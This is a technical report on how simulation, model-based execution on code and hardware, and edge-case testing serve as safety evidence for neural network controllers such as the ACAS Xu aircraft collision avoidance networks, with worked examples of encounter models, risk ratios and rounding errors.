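# Simulation, model execution and edge-case testing as safety evidence for neural network controllers

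## What a neural network controller is and what a test can claim about it

A neural network control system is a machine, such as an aircraft, car or spacecraft, whose control decisions come wholly or partly from a trained neural network. The network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training algorithm sets from examples. Researchers have trained networks to steer cars from camera images, keep a taxiing aircraft near the middle of the runway, and advise unmanned aircraft which way to turn when another aircraft comes close. Errors in these systems can kill people, so a developer has to show that the controller behaves as intended before anyone depends on it.

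Most of the safety evidence for a neural network controller comes from running it and watching what happens. Developers simulate it in situations like those it will meet, run it as an executable model and then on its real hardware, and test it at the edges of its operating conditions. The alternative is a mathematical proof that covers every situation. Such proofs exist for some small networks, but Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett report in *Closing the Loop* (2026) that the best current tools do not yet handle the network sizes and nonlinear dynamics of autonomous machines.

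### The control loop

Engineers call the physical system under control the plant. Zhang and Li (2019), in *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software*, describe a loop in which sensors send information to the controller, the controller sends decisions to the actuators (motors, valves, control surfaces), and the actuators act on the physical world. The sensors then measure the plant's new state, and the cycle repeats. This is called a closed loop because each action changes the controller's next input.

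The plant changes continuously, while the controller runs at fixed intervals. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) describes the timing. At the start of each period, a sampler reads the plant's state, and the controller must compute a command before the period ends. The actuators apply that command when the next period begins and hold it constant until that period ends. While a command is being applied, the reading it is based on is therefore between one and two periods old.

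The most closely studied example is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its original design looks up each manoeuvre in tables that take more than 2 gigabytes, too much for older avionics, so researchers proposed replacing the tables with 45 small networks that together take about 3 megabytes. The controller receives the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), the intruder's relative heading, both speeds, the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation, and its own previous advisory. Once a second it issues one of five advisories: no turn needed, or a turn to the left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second.

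The weights of these networks stay fixed after training, and the methods below assume this. Zhang and Li point out that such a network is deterministic, so the same input always gives the same output. Other controllers keep learning in operation, so a test result may describe weights that have since changed.

### Open-loop properties and closed-loop safety

An open-loop property is a statement about the network's output for given inputs, without the plant. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) gives the example that the network commands a turn if the intruder is directly ahead and closing. Verification tools can prove such a property for a whole range of inputs, but *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) calls these properties "only sanity checks".

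Closed-loop safety concerns where the plant goes. For ACAS Xu, it means that the two aircraft never have a near mid-air collision, defined as coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Bak and Tran explain that an open-loop proof does not establish this. Whether a turn avoids a collision depends on how the aircraft responds to the command, which the network's inputs and outputs do not describe. The controller also runs again every second and may reverse its advice.

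Bak and Tran found an encounter in which the network behaves as a sensible open-loop property would require, yet a near mid-air collision follows. The network commands a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but the unmanned aircraft is flying too slowly for the turn to carry it clear. They suggest that a longer detection range might fix the problem. Inspecting the turn command alone would not have suggested this remedy.

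*Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems* (Tran and Xiang, 2020) distinguishes specifications for a network alone, which constrain its outputs, from specifications for a control system, which constrain the states of the plant. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug delivery system rather than an aircraft, also finds that tools that examine a network in isolation cannot establish that the closed loop stays safe over time. A controller can also violate an open-loop property without causing harm if the violation occurs only in states the closed loop never reaches.

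### What a safety claim covers

Any safety claim must state the range of conditions it covers, which engineers call the operational design domain. In *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems*, Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues (2023) propose that a developer list every external condition the system may meet, such as location, weather, time of day, traffic and the type of intruder, and the expected proportion of each. For the ACAS Xu networks, Bak and Tran take the range from the training data: distances up to 60,760 feet, speeds from 100 to 1,200 feet per second for the aircraft itself and from 0 to 1,200 for the intruder, and all angles.

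The strongest claim a developer could make is universal: no permitted starting state and no permitted disturbance leads to an unsafe state. Write $X$ for the set of starting states, $W$ for the set of disturbances (gusts, sensor errors, turns by the intruder) and $U$ for the unsafe states. Let $x_t$ be the state at step $t$, including the command then in force, and let $N$ be the network and $f$ the rule by which the system moves from one step to the next:

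$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t,\, N(x_t),\, w_t)$$

Over $H$ steps the universal safety claim is then

$$\forall x_0 \in X,\;\; \forall w_0, \dots, w_{H-1} \in W,\;\; \forall t \in \{0, \dots, H\}: \quad x_t \notin U.$$

Akinwande and colleagues use a definition of this form and add a second condition, that every trajectory reaches a goal. Without this condition, a controller that never moved the machine could count as safe.

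The strength of the claim depends on the sets in the formula. Clavière and colleagues examine encounters in which the intruder appears 8,000 feet away, the two aircraft fly at 700 and 600 feet per second, and the run lasts at most 20 seconds. Bak and Tran let both speeds vary over the full range and start beyond 60,760 feet. Proofs of safety in these two settings would establish very different claims about the same type of controller. Both settings also assume an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, and Bak and Tran further assume perfect sensors and instant compliance with every advisory. They argue that a system should at least be safe under ideal assumptions. The set $W$ must also be limited because, as they note, a faster intruder that manoeuvres with hostile intent can force a collision, so a universal claim that allowed for such an intruder would be false however well the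 network performed.

A claim can also be narrower than it looks if it covers only certain moments. Bak and Tran check for collisions once a second. Two aircraft meeting head-on at 1,200 feet per second each would close 2,400 feet in that time. The unsafe zone is 1,000 feet across, so they could pass through it between checks without being detected. Bak and Tran note that enlarging the sets of states in the analysis can extend the method to continuous time.

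A series of $n$ tests establishes much less, only that $n$ particular trajectories stayed out of $U$. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) simulated a taxiing aircraft from nine starting positions across the runway. In every run, the aircraft stayed on the runway and converged to a point near the centre. The paper concludes that these runs support the hypothesis that the controller is safe but do not guarantee it, because they do not cover all possible trajectories.

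One run that enters $U$ refutes the universal claim, at least for the plant model in the simulation. Whether the real machine would fail in the same way depends on how faithful the model is. No finite number of passing runs proves the claim when $X$ is continuous, because untested states lie between any two tested ones. Some methods described by Tran and Xiang cover those untested states with a proven bound on how much the network's output can change within a small region of inputs. The proof then depends on the bound as well as the runs.

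A computer can represent only finitely many states, but there are usually too many to test one by one. Five 32-bit inputs allow up to $2^{160}$ combinations, or about $10^{48}$. Bak and Tran describe how to make the number manageable by rounding the inputs to a coarse grid before they reach the network. Running the network once for each grid point then proves or disproves an open-loop property, but only for the controller with the rounding built in.

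Between the universal claim and the bare record of $n$ runs lies a statistical one, that failures are rarer than some figure $p$. It requires a stated probability distribution $D$ over starting states and disturbances:

$$P_D\big(x_t \in U \text{ for some } t \le H\big) < p.$$

A statistical claim about a controller's failure rate can be true even if the controller sometimes fails, and it can change when the distribution of encounters changes. Many of the collisions that Bak and Tran found involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder. A developer who samples few such encounters will measure a lower failure rate than one who samples many, even with the same network. Statistical claims still matter because aviation requirements often take this form. Clavière and colleagues cite the rule that a catastrophic failure must have a probability below $10^{-9}$ per flight hour. Developers can also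 support such claims without sampling. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) derives bounds on risk by model checking, an exhaustive calculation over a probabilistic model of the encounter, on the ground that good performance in random simulations cannot guarantee safe actions in all scenarios.

### Why conventional assurance fits a trained network poorly

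For ordinary safety-critical software, tests are only part of the safety evidence. Under DO-178C, the main standard for aviation software, developers trace every line of code to a requirement and every requirement to code. Gariel and colleagues say this is meant to ensure that each line is there for a reason and no requirement goes unaddressed. A reviewer can then inspect the program as well as run it.

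The code that runs a neural network is a short sequence of multiplications and additions, and the network's weights determine nearly all of its behaviour. In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) consider it practically impossible to map individual weights to the functions they serve, so developers cannot meet the standard's traceability objectives for the trained model. Developers of conventional software also measure how much of the code their tests execute, because unexecuted code may hide unintended behaviour. This measure does not show how thoroughly a network has been tested. Dmitriev and colleagues cite a finding that a single randomly picked input executed 100% of the code.

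Even with better tracing tools, testers would often lack a complete written description of what the network should do. Clavière and colleagues observe that the intended behaviour is usually defined by a set of example data, which gives the right answer only at isolated points. Collision avoidance is a partial exception, since the original table gives a reference answer for every entry. Even there, the networks that Julian and Kochenderfer trained for a simplified vertical system chose the table's advisory only 94.9% of the time. They write that the differences may or may not affect performance, and comparing the networks with the table cannot settle whether they do.

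A neural network with fixed weights, running on deterministic code, gives the same result when a test is repeated. For such a network, *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) is wrong to argue that the same input does not reliably return the same output, as is Embedded Computing Design's *ISO 8800 Is Coming to Your Next Platform Program* (2026), which makes a similar argument about cars. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* also quotes a European regulatory report to the effect that the link between requirements and implementation is "statistical rather than deterministic". The route from the requirement, through training data, to the behaviour is indeed statistical.

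Standards bodies have known of the mismatch for some time. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) reviewed whether existing aerospace standards were compatible with machine learning. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the European regulator was still moving toward domain-specific requirements in September 2026. Engineers meanwhile have to show safety by observing the program rather than reading it. Gariel and colleagues contrast a radar, whose every processing step engineers can model from physics, with a camera and a network, whose performance they have to measure from the outside.

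### The three methods

Direct simulation means running the controller and a model of the plant forward in time from a set of starting states and checking the outcome. At each step, the program passes the current state to the network and uses the resulting command to advance the equations of motion by one control period. It repeats this until the run ends or the state enters the unsafe set. The starting states usually come from representative scenarios, which developers choose or sample to resemble the conditions they expect in use. Zhang and Li describe high-fidelity simulation as common practice in the car industry, where it reduces the cost of testing.

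Model-based execution means running the controller as an executable model, then as generated code, then on the target hardware, and comparing the results. The comparison can reveal faults that a simulation of the network alone would miss, such as a command that arrives too late or a number that the hardware rounds differently. MathWorks' *Verify and Deploy Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xu Neural Networks* illustrates an early part of this process. Engineers first verify the 45 networks in isolation, then place them in an executable block diagram of the whole system and run closed-loop scenarios. The terms for all three methods vary in meaning, and this one varies most. Dmitriev and colleagues, following the aviation supplement on model-based development, use "simulation" for executing a model of the software, while other engineers use "model-based" for an entire way of designing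 software. This report uses "model-based execution" only in the narrow sense defined above.

Edge-case testing means running the controller at or near a limit of the operational design domain, such as with an intruder at the top of the permitted speed range, or in rare combinations of ordinary conditions. Low sun, a wet runway and a crosswind together may be one such combination. Engineers can choose the cases by hand, as Gariel and colleagues recommend for the data set that tests the finished network, or use falsification, in which a program searches for a run that violates a stated requirement. Clavière and colleagues point out that finding such a run proves the system unsafe, but some unsafe systems may pass the search, so failing to find one does not prove safety.

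## Direct simulation of representative scenarios

A simulation campaign runs the closed loop many times from different starting states. Developers first define a scenario distribution, which gives the possible starting states and disturbances and their probabilities. For each run, they draw a scenario from this distribution, and the program alternates between the network and the plant model until the run ends. A checking routine then records whether the system met its requirement. After all the runs, developers summarize the results in a figure such as a failure rate. If a random number generator picks the scenarios, the method is called Monte Carlo simulation.

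### A braking car

In a simple invented example, a car must stop within 45 metres from any speed between 0 and 25 m/s (90 km/h). A neural network reads the speed every 0.1 seconds and sets the brakes. It commands a deceleration of 8 m/s² at every speed except those strictly between 21.1 and 21.2 m/s, where a fault left over from training makes it command none. The example assumes, for simplicity, that the brakes apply each command immediately and in full.

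The scenario distribution has one variable, the starting speed, and every speed in the range is equally likely. The plant model needs two equations. Let $v_k$ be the speed in m/s at step $k$, $s_k$ the distance covered in metres and $a_k$ the commanded deceleration. Then

$$v_{k+1} = \max(0,\; v_k - 0.1\,a_k), \qquad s_{k+1} = s_k + 0.1\cdot\frac{v_k + v_{k+1}}{2}.$$

A run ends when the car stops, which counts as a pass, or when $s_k$ exceeds 45, which counts as a crash.

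From 25 m/s, the speed falls by 0.8 m/s per step. It drops from 21.8 to 21.0 m/s, skipping the faulty band, and the car stops after about 39 metres. From 24.35 m/s, the next readings are 23.55, 22.75, 21.95 and 21.15. At 21.15 m/s the network commands no braking, so the speed stays the same and the network continues to command no braking. The car reaches this speed after 9.1 metres and crosses the 45-metre mark 1.7 seconds later, still travelling at 76 km/h.

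Every start that leads into the band ends in a crash. These starts lie in the band itself, from 21.1 to 21.2 m/s, and one to four steps above it, at 21.9 to 22.0, 22.7 to 22.8, 23.5 to 23.6 and 24.3 to 24.4 m/s. The next interval would begin at 25.1 m/s, outside the range. The five intervals cover 0.5 m/s out of 25, so 2% of all starts fail, although the network gives a wrong output for only 0.4% of its inputs. The failure rate is five times the error rate because a braking car passes through many speeds, and a wrong output at one of them is enough to cause a crash.

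Whether a tester finds the fault depends on how they choose the starting speeds. Runs from all 26 whole-number speeds pass. The run closest to failing starts at 22 m/s, drops to exactly 21.2 m/s and keeps braking. Even 251 runs, spaced a tenth of a metre per second apart, would all pass in exact arithmetic, because speeds on that grid stay on it and none of them lies strictly inside the band. Random starts do better here. Each one passes with probability 0.98, so a hundred all pass with probability $0.98^{100}$, or about 13%. A hundred random runs would reveal the fault about 87% of the time.

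The 2% figure holds only for this scenario distribution. If the starting speeds were spread evenly between 20 and 25 m/s, 10% of runs would fail, and if the car never went faster than 20 m/s, none would. To estimate the failure rate in use, a developer therefore needs data on how often each situation occurs.

### Encounter models for aircraft

Developers of aircraft collision avoidance systems have built scenario distributions from radar recordings since the 1980s. These distributions, called encounter models, describe probabilistically how two aircraft move when they come close to each other. Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2008), in *A Comprehensive Aircraft Encounter Model of the National Airspace System*, explain that near mid-air collisions are too rare for recordings alone to provide enough test cases, so testers have to generalise from the observed encounters and generate millions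 of new ones.

*Correlated Encounter Model for Cooperative Aircraft in the National Airspace System* (Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues, 2008) describes the version of MIT Lincoln Laboratory's US model for aircraft that carry transponders, at least one of them in contact with air traffic control. The team built the model from about 24 million flight hours of tracks, recorded by more than 120 radars from December 2007 to August 2008. They searched the tracks for pairs of aircraft that came close enough for a collision avoidance system to react, then removed formation flights, military exercises and approaches to parallel runways, which left 411,867 encounters.

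Two Bayesian networks generate new encounters from these data. A Bayesian network consists of variables joined by arrows, and each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on the variables pointing to it. Both networks are part of the test environment, not the controller, and neither is a neural network.

The first network sets up each encounter with an altitude, airspace class, aircraft types, speeds, accelerations, climb rates, turn rates, the angle at which the aircraft approach each other, and how far apart they would pass if neither took avoiding action. The program samples these one after another. For example, it might first draw the altitude layer between 10,000 and 18,000 feet, then draw the airspace class from that layer's row of the table, in which 27,293 of 28,204 recorded encounters fell outside the three classes of controlled airspace that the model treats separately.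 Each later draw depends on earlier ones in the same way. Without these dependencies, the program would produce aircraft that Kochenderfer and colleagues consider unrealistic, such as ones that climb steeply while turning hard.

The second network advances the encounter by drawing a new climb rate and turn rate for each aircraft every second, given the current ones. These rates usually change little. In the lowest altitude layer, an aircraft in roughly level flight was still level one second later in 99.7% of recorded cases. But an aircraft can manoeuvre several times during an encounter, whereas earlier models allowed only one manoeuvre in each dimension. This matters because the tracking software in a collision avoidance system lags behind an intruder that suddenly turns or climbs.

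To make the two aircraft meet, the program simulates each aircraft's manoeuvres separately, then shifts and rotates the two tracks until they pass at the sampled distance and angle. The simulation usually starts 40 seconds before the closest approach and ends 10 seconds after it.

Lincoln Laboratory's simulator runs each encounter as a closed loop. A sensor model adds measurement errors to the true positions, the collision avoidance logic determines whether to issue an advisory, a pilot model sets how quickly and strongly the crew responds, and equations of motion advance the aircraft. In 2008, the laboratory's parallel computers could run several million encounters within hours.

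Kochenderfer and colleagues checked the model on features that they had not built into it. The two aircraft crossed in altitude in 12.46% of encounters in the radar data and 11.42% of 10,000 generated encounters. They closed on each other very slowly in 0.34% of the radar encounters and 0.56% of the generated ones. The crossing rates match well, but the slow-closure rates are further apart in relative terms. Because existing systems handle slow closures badly and the model generates too many of them, this error is more likely to make a system look worse than better.

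A larger problem arises when developers apply the model to unmanned aircraft, which ACAS Xu and its networks are meant for, because almost all the traffic in the recordings had pilots on board. The team warns that unmanned aircraft probably turn and climb at different rates, and may meet other aircraft in different ways if air traffic controllers handle them differently. If so, a simulation campaign of any size would measure the failure rate for the wrong population.

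### Near mid-air collision rates and the risk ratio

A campaign yields the probability that an encounter ends in a near mid-air collision, or NMAC. Multiplying it by the number of encounters per flight hour gives a rate:

$$\lambda_{\text{NMAC}} = P(\text{NMAC} \mid \text{encounter}) \times \lambda_{\text{encounter}}.$$

Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar (2009), in *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1*, used the US model in this way. TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, is the rule-based system on large airliners that tells pilots to climb, descend or hold a vertical speed. Without TCAS, the model gave an NMAC probability of 0.0030 per encounter. At 0.0163 encounters per flight hour, that is about one NMAC in 20,000 flight hours.

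Developers measure what a system contributes by simulating the same encounters with and without it. *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) defines the risk ratio as the probability of a near mid-air collision (NMAC) with the system divided by the probability without it. A ratio of 1 means no benefit, and a ratio of 0 means no NMACs remain. Espindle and colleagues simulated 500,000 encounters to compare the version of TCAS then in service with a proposed upgrade.

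| Encounter | Risk ratio, version 7.0 | Risk ratio, version 7.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both aircraft equipped, both crews respond | 1.61% | 1.59% |
| Both aircraft equipped, one crew does not respond | 9.85% | 9.61% |
| Intruder not equipped | 12.45% | 12.29% |

The upgrade improved the result in every row, but only slightly. When it changed the vertical distance between the aircraft at closest approach, it increased that distance 91% of the time. The team concluded that keeping the old version was riskier than replacing it.

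The differences between the rows are much larger than those between the versions. When one crew ignores its advisory, the risk ratio rises about sixfold, so the result depends heavily on the pilot model. Kuchar and Drumm used radar data from the Boston area for 2005 and 2006 to check the usual assumption that the crew reacts within 5 seconds and reaches a climb of 1,500 feet per minute. Only 13% of responses to climb advisories matched this assumption. In 63% of cases the crew moved the right way but more slowly or gently, and in 24% it moved the opposite way, in some cases probably because it could see the other aircraft and judged the advisory unnecessary.

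Two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, killing 71 people, partly because one crew did the opposite of its TCAS advisory. That crew's advisory was to climb and the other crew's was to descend, but both descended, the first on an air traffic controller's instruction. A simulation in which both crews always follow their advisories cannot produce that sequence, however many encounters it covers.

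The choice of encounter model also changes the result. TCAS has a lower risk ratio on the US model than on the European one. Espindle and colleagues attribute this partly to the larger share of aircraft that fly level in US encounters (60 to 75%, against 35 to 55% in Europe), because TCAS is less effective against intruders that are climbing or descending. A low risk ratio can still accompany a high rate of NMACs. Encounters are about seven times as frequent in the United States as in Europe, so the NMAC rate without TCAS is also about seven times as high.

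### How ACAS X works and how developers simulate it

The US Federal Aviation Administration has sponsored ACAS X, a family of systems, to succeed TCAS. ACAS X replaces TCAS's hand-written rules with a table of numbers. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss et al., 2025) describes how designers calculate this table. They treat an encounter as a Markov decision process, a model in which the next state depends on the current state, the chosen action and chance. They assign a large penalty to a collision and smaller penalties to issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory. Without the smaller penalties, the system would interrupt pilots whenever an alert could reduce the risk at all.

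A computer then divides the possible states into a grid and works backwards from the moment of collision, using a method called dynamic programming. For the time step before the collision, it calculates the expected cost of each advisory at each grid point from the chances of ending up in each final state. It stores these costs, moves back another step, and repeats the calculation using the stored costs. In flight, the system's imperfect sensors cannot determine the exact state, so it looks up the costs for a set of possible states, averages them weighted by each state's likelihood, and issues the advisory with the lowest average cost.

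The standardised ACAS X uses these numeric tables, and the neural networks are still a proposed way to compress them. A developer can simulate either version with the same program, which at each step looks up the costs in the table or calculates them with the network.

Simulation is a natural way to compare the network with the table. Julian and Kochenderfer's networks gave different advisories from their table about 5% of the time, but this figure is not a failure rate, because the differences may occur in states that aircraft often pass through or in states where any advisory would be acceptable. Simulating the same encounters once with the table and once with the network measures how the differences change the probability of a near mid-air collision (NMAC) for the encounters in the sample.

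Developers usually test a variant of ACAS X on several sets of encounters, because no single set contains every kind of difficulty. Katz, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories*, did so for a table that advises an aircraft only to speed up or slow down. Operators of air taxis had an interest in such a system because it would keep aircraft on their approved routes. One set of encounters came from the US radar model, another paired rotorcraft with rotorcraft, and a third paired a hovering aircraft with a passing aeroplane. Over the $n$ encounters in a set, the team calculated

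$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, P_i(\text{NMAC} \mid \text{with system})}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, P_i(\text{NMAC} \mid \text{without system})}.$$

Because the altimeters have random errors, each encounter has a probability of failure rather than a simple pass or fail result. The weight $w_i$ comes from the encounter model. When developers deliberately sample dangerous encounters more often, a technique called importance sampling, the weight restores each encounter to its real frequency.

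On the radar-based set, the risk ratios for speed advisories alone were 6 to 69 times those for vertical or horizontal advisories. They also exceeded the International Civil Aviation Organization's targets of 0.18 against an unequipped intruder and 0.04 against an equipped one, a failure found in simulation before anyone had to fly the system.

### What a risk ratio hides

A collision avoidance system can lower the total risk and still cause collisions that would not have happened without it. Kuchar and Drumm describe how TCAS can give bad advice. It updates its estimates once a second and filters them, so they lag when an aircraft accelerates suddenly. TCAS may then choose the wrong direction, and if the two aircraft would otherwise have passed safely, following its advice can cause a collision.

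Since developers run each encounter both with and without the system, they can separate the two kinds of NMAC. Call an NMAC unresolved if it happens in both runs and induced if it happens only with the system. With $p_0$ for the NMAC probability without the system,

$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{P(\text{unresolved}) + P(\text{induced})}{p_0}.$$

Suppose that a million encounters contain 3,000 NMACs when no system is on board, in line with the probability of 0.0030 in the US model. One system prevents all but 48 of them and induces none. Another prevents all 3,000 but induces 48 in encounters that would have ended safely. Both have a risk ratio of 1.6%, but a regulator or a passenger may well see induced NMACs differently from unprevented ones. An engineer would too, because the remedies differ. The first system may need to act earlier or more strongly, while the second has to stop acting in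 some situations where it now does.

The distinction also affects which encounters a campaign should contain. Most encounters in the US model involve no NMAC even without a collision avoidance system. Kochenderfer and colleagues still simulate them, despite the extra computing time, because a system might induce a collision in one of them. A sample of only aircraft on a collision course would contain no induced NMACs, whatever the system did.

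Chludzinski (1999) used the same comparison to analyse an earlier version of TCAS, with the outcome without TCAS as the reference. He counted an NMAC whenever the vertical separation at closest approach was 100 feet or less. He found 639 simulated encounters that ended in an NMAC although both aircraft had TCAS and both pilots responded properly, and sorted them into 30 categories. Engineers can use the individual cases to find where the logic goes wrong, which they cannot do from a single ratio. The count of 639 is not a failure rate.

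Averaging can also hide a concentration of failures in one type of encounter. In the hovering set that Katz and colleagues simulated, speed and horizontal advisories looked about equally good, with risk ratios of 0.209 and 0.172. When the team sorted the NMACs by the angle between the aircraft's headings, those with speed advisories clustered in head-on and overtaking encounters, while those with horizontal advisories were spread more evenly. Slowing down only delays a head-on collision. An operator whose aircraft fly in opposite directions along the same corridor would have far more head-on encounters than this set contains, so its risk ratio with speed advisories would be much higher than 0.209.

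### Monte Carlo runs for spacecraft controllers

In *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (2024), European Space Agency researchers describe Monte Carlo simulation as the standard way to test neural networks that control spacecraft, but they see serious gaps in it. A controller with many input variables needs a very large number of runs to cover the range of inputs, and even then the runs tend to miss edge cases. The researchers are more concerned that simulation tests only a finite set of points, because the untested points between them could include adversarial examples, which are inputs that make a network fail in unexpected ways.

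Both objections rule out Monte Carlo runs as proof of the universal safety claim, but they are weaker against a statistical claim. Random runs estimate the proportion of starting states that lead to failure, and for a given failure rate the precision of that estimate depends on the number of runs, not the number of input variables. If the spacecraft encounters the same distribution of states as the simulation, a failure region that the runs nearly always miss must also be rare in use. The estimate no longer applies if an unmodelled sensor fault or a change of mission puts the spacecraft in that region more often.

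The ESA researchers propose to follow whole patches of starting states at once. They approximate the trajectories from each patch with Taylor polynomials, as a continuous function of the starting state, and use many such polynomials to cover the range. They then add an overestimate of the approximation error and calculate rigorous bounds on a quantity such as the distance of closest approach. If the bounds for a patch stay within the mission's tolerances, so does every trajectory from that patch, including those that random sampling would miss. Like the Monte Carlo results, these bounds hold only for the equations of motion used in the calculation.

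## Running the controller as a model, as code and on its hardware

Simulation tests usually run the controller on an ordinary computer, often in the same software that trained it. In an aircraft or a car, the controller runs as compiled code on a small processor wired to sensors and actuators. In model-based execution, developers replace the simulated parts of the controller with real ones in stages and repeat the tests at each stage.

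### From model to hardware

Engineers usually distinguish four stages, each named after the part that is "in the loop" with a simulated plant. The table follows the comparison in MathWorks' *What Is Hardware-in-the-Loop (HIL)?* and adds a column for the faults that typically show up first at each stage.

| Stage | Controller | Connection to the plant | Plant | Faults that show up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
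| Model in the loop (MIL) | Executable model | Inside the simulation | Simulated | Wrong logic, mismatched units, swapped signals |
| Software in the loop (SIL) | Compiled code on the development computer | Inside the simulation | Simulated | Rounding, number conversion, errors in the generated code |
| Processor in the loop (PIL) | Compiled code on the target processor | Network or serial cable | Simulated, not in real time | Compiler faults, too little memory, slow execution |
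| Hardware in the loop (HIL) | Complete controller hardware | Real electrical signals | Simulated in real time | Late commands, sensor delay, wiring and communication faults |

At the model stage, engineers test how the network works with the blocks around it. MathWorks' model of ACAS Xu has one network for each combination of previous advisory and vertical separation, so other blocks must select the right network at each step. They must also supply its inputs in the right units. If a block sends an angle in degrees to a network trained on radians, every open-loop proof about the network still holds, but the aircraft turns at the wrong time.

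In the software stage, a tool translates the model into source code, usually C. The model normally uses floating-point numbers, which work like scientific notation. *An Empirical Evaluation of White-box and Black-box Test Case Prioritization Techniques* (2025) describes a common switch at this stage to the fixed-point numbers that the target processor will use. Fixed-point numbers have a set number of digits after the point, so they are less precise for small values. MathWorks' *How Do We Know Our System Will Actually Work?* recommends this stage for finding precision and number-conversion errors.

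The code then runs on the target processor or, according to MathWorks' *Test Generated Code with SIL and PIL Simulations*, on a program that imitates the processor's instructions. This stage is mainly for finding faults introduced by the compiler. *An Empirical Evaluation* reports that developers often skip it and go straight to the complete hardware. When they do, a compiler fault first appears on a test bench where the cables, sensor interfaces or timing could also have caused the failure.

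On a hardware-in-the-loop bench, the controller receives the same kinds of electrical signals as in the finished machine. The bench can also imitate a broken sensor or a short circuit, which would be dangerous to try on a real aircraft. But the plant, in this case the aircraft, is still simulated with equations. If the simulated aircraft turns faster than the real one would, the error affects all four stages, and the controller can pass every test despite it.

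### Back-to-back testing

In back-to-back testing, engineers give identical inputs to the trained model and the deployed code and compare the outputs. They can reuse the inputs from earlier simulations, as MathWorks' *About SIL and PIL Simulations* suggests. MathWorks' *Numerical Consistency of Model and Generated Code Simulation Results* requires fixed-point results to agree in every bit but allows floating-point results to differ within a tolerance that engineers choose. If the outputs differ by more than that, engineers record each block's output in both versions to find where they diverge. One possible cause is that the generated code uses a different mathematics library.

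Floating-point results need a tolerance because a computer keeps only a limited number of digits. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give the example of $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$, which gives 1 in double precision but 0 in single precision, because single precision cannot store $2^{24} + 1$. The order of operations also matters. In double precision, with rounding downwards, $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$ gives 0, while $2^{53} - 2^{53} + 1$ gives 1. A network adds up thousands of products, and *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that parallel processors may add them in a different order from run to run.

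A developer could demand exact agreement, but would then have to copy the training software's order of operations and control how the compiler stores intermediate results. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, instead derive a tolerance from the network's requirements. Let $f(x)$ be the correct answer, $\hat f_1(x)$ the trained network's answer and $\hat f_2(x)$ the deployed code's answer. Then

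$$|f(x) - \hat f_2(x)| \;\le\; |f(x) - \hat f_1(x)| + |\hat f_1(x) - \hat f_2(x)|.$$

If the requirement allows an error of $R$ and the trained network is never wrong by more than $E$, the code may differ from the network by up to $R - E$. The team applied this to a network that estimates a helicopter's weight. Its largest error was 0.55 against a limit of 1.0, which left a margin of about 0.44. Other requirements were stricter. The network had to explain at least 83% of the variation in the true values and explained 84.1%, so the code could differ by only 0.008.

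Single-precision code on an embedded processor differed from the trained network by at most 0.0000007 on 4,288 test inputs. The team also tried coarser number formats on an Intel server. The largest difference was 0.003 with standard 16-bit floating-point numbers and 0.002 with 14-bit integers, both within the margin. With 12-bit integers it was about 0.02, which exceeded the margin.

None of the open-source code generators the team considered could handle this type of network, so the engineers rebuilt it by hand in another tool. The comparison checked that manual step, but only on the test inputs, and Valot and colleagues leave a proof that the tolerance holds for all inputs to future work. If a controller rounds its inputs to a small enough grid, running both versions on every input would show whether it does.

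### When rounding changes the action

Close agreement between scores may not be enough if the controller chooses the action with the highest score. Suppose the last layer of a network receives the values 0.8 and 0.6 and uses them to score a left turn and a right turn. To save memory, a developer rounds the weights to two decimal places.

| Weights | Score for left | Score for right | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
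| As trained | 0.306 × 0.8 + 0.497 × 0.6 = 0.5430 | 0.444 × 0.8 + 0.314 × 0.6 = 0.5436 | Right |
| Rounded | 0.31 × 0.8 + 0.50 × 0.6 = 0.5480 | 0.44 × 0.8 + 0.31 × 0.6 = 0.5380 | Left |

Neither score changes by more than 0.0056, so a back-to-back test with a tolerance of 0.01 would pass even though the aircraft now turns the other way.

If rounding changes each score by at most $\varepsilon$, it cannot change the chosen action when the best score leads by more than $2\varepsilon$. The threshold is $2\varepsilon$ because the best score may fall by $\varepsilon$ while the runner-up rises by $\varepsilon$. Engineers can therefore compare the chosen actions as well as the scores, and add test inputs on which two actions nearly tie.

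Experiments with text classifiers show the same pattern. In *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026), rounding to 8 bits on a graphics processor changed one label in 192 for each of two model families. Every changed label was for an input with one of the smallest leads. Moving the models to a different processor without rounding changed no labels in 128 comparisons per family. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) warns that converting a model for use on a device can change a few percent of its decisions without changing its overall accuracy, and proposes a small set of probe inputs to find such changes before release.

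A changed action is not always harmful. In ACAS X, the scores represent expected costs, so two nearly tied advisories are about equally good by the designers' calculation. Alternating between left and right would be more worrying, because the aircraft might end up flying straight ahead. ACAS X makes this less likely by penalizing reversals of an advisory.

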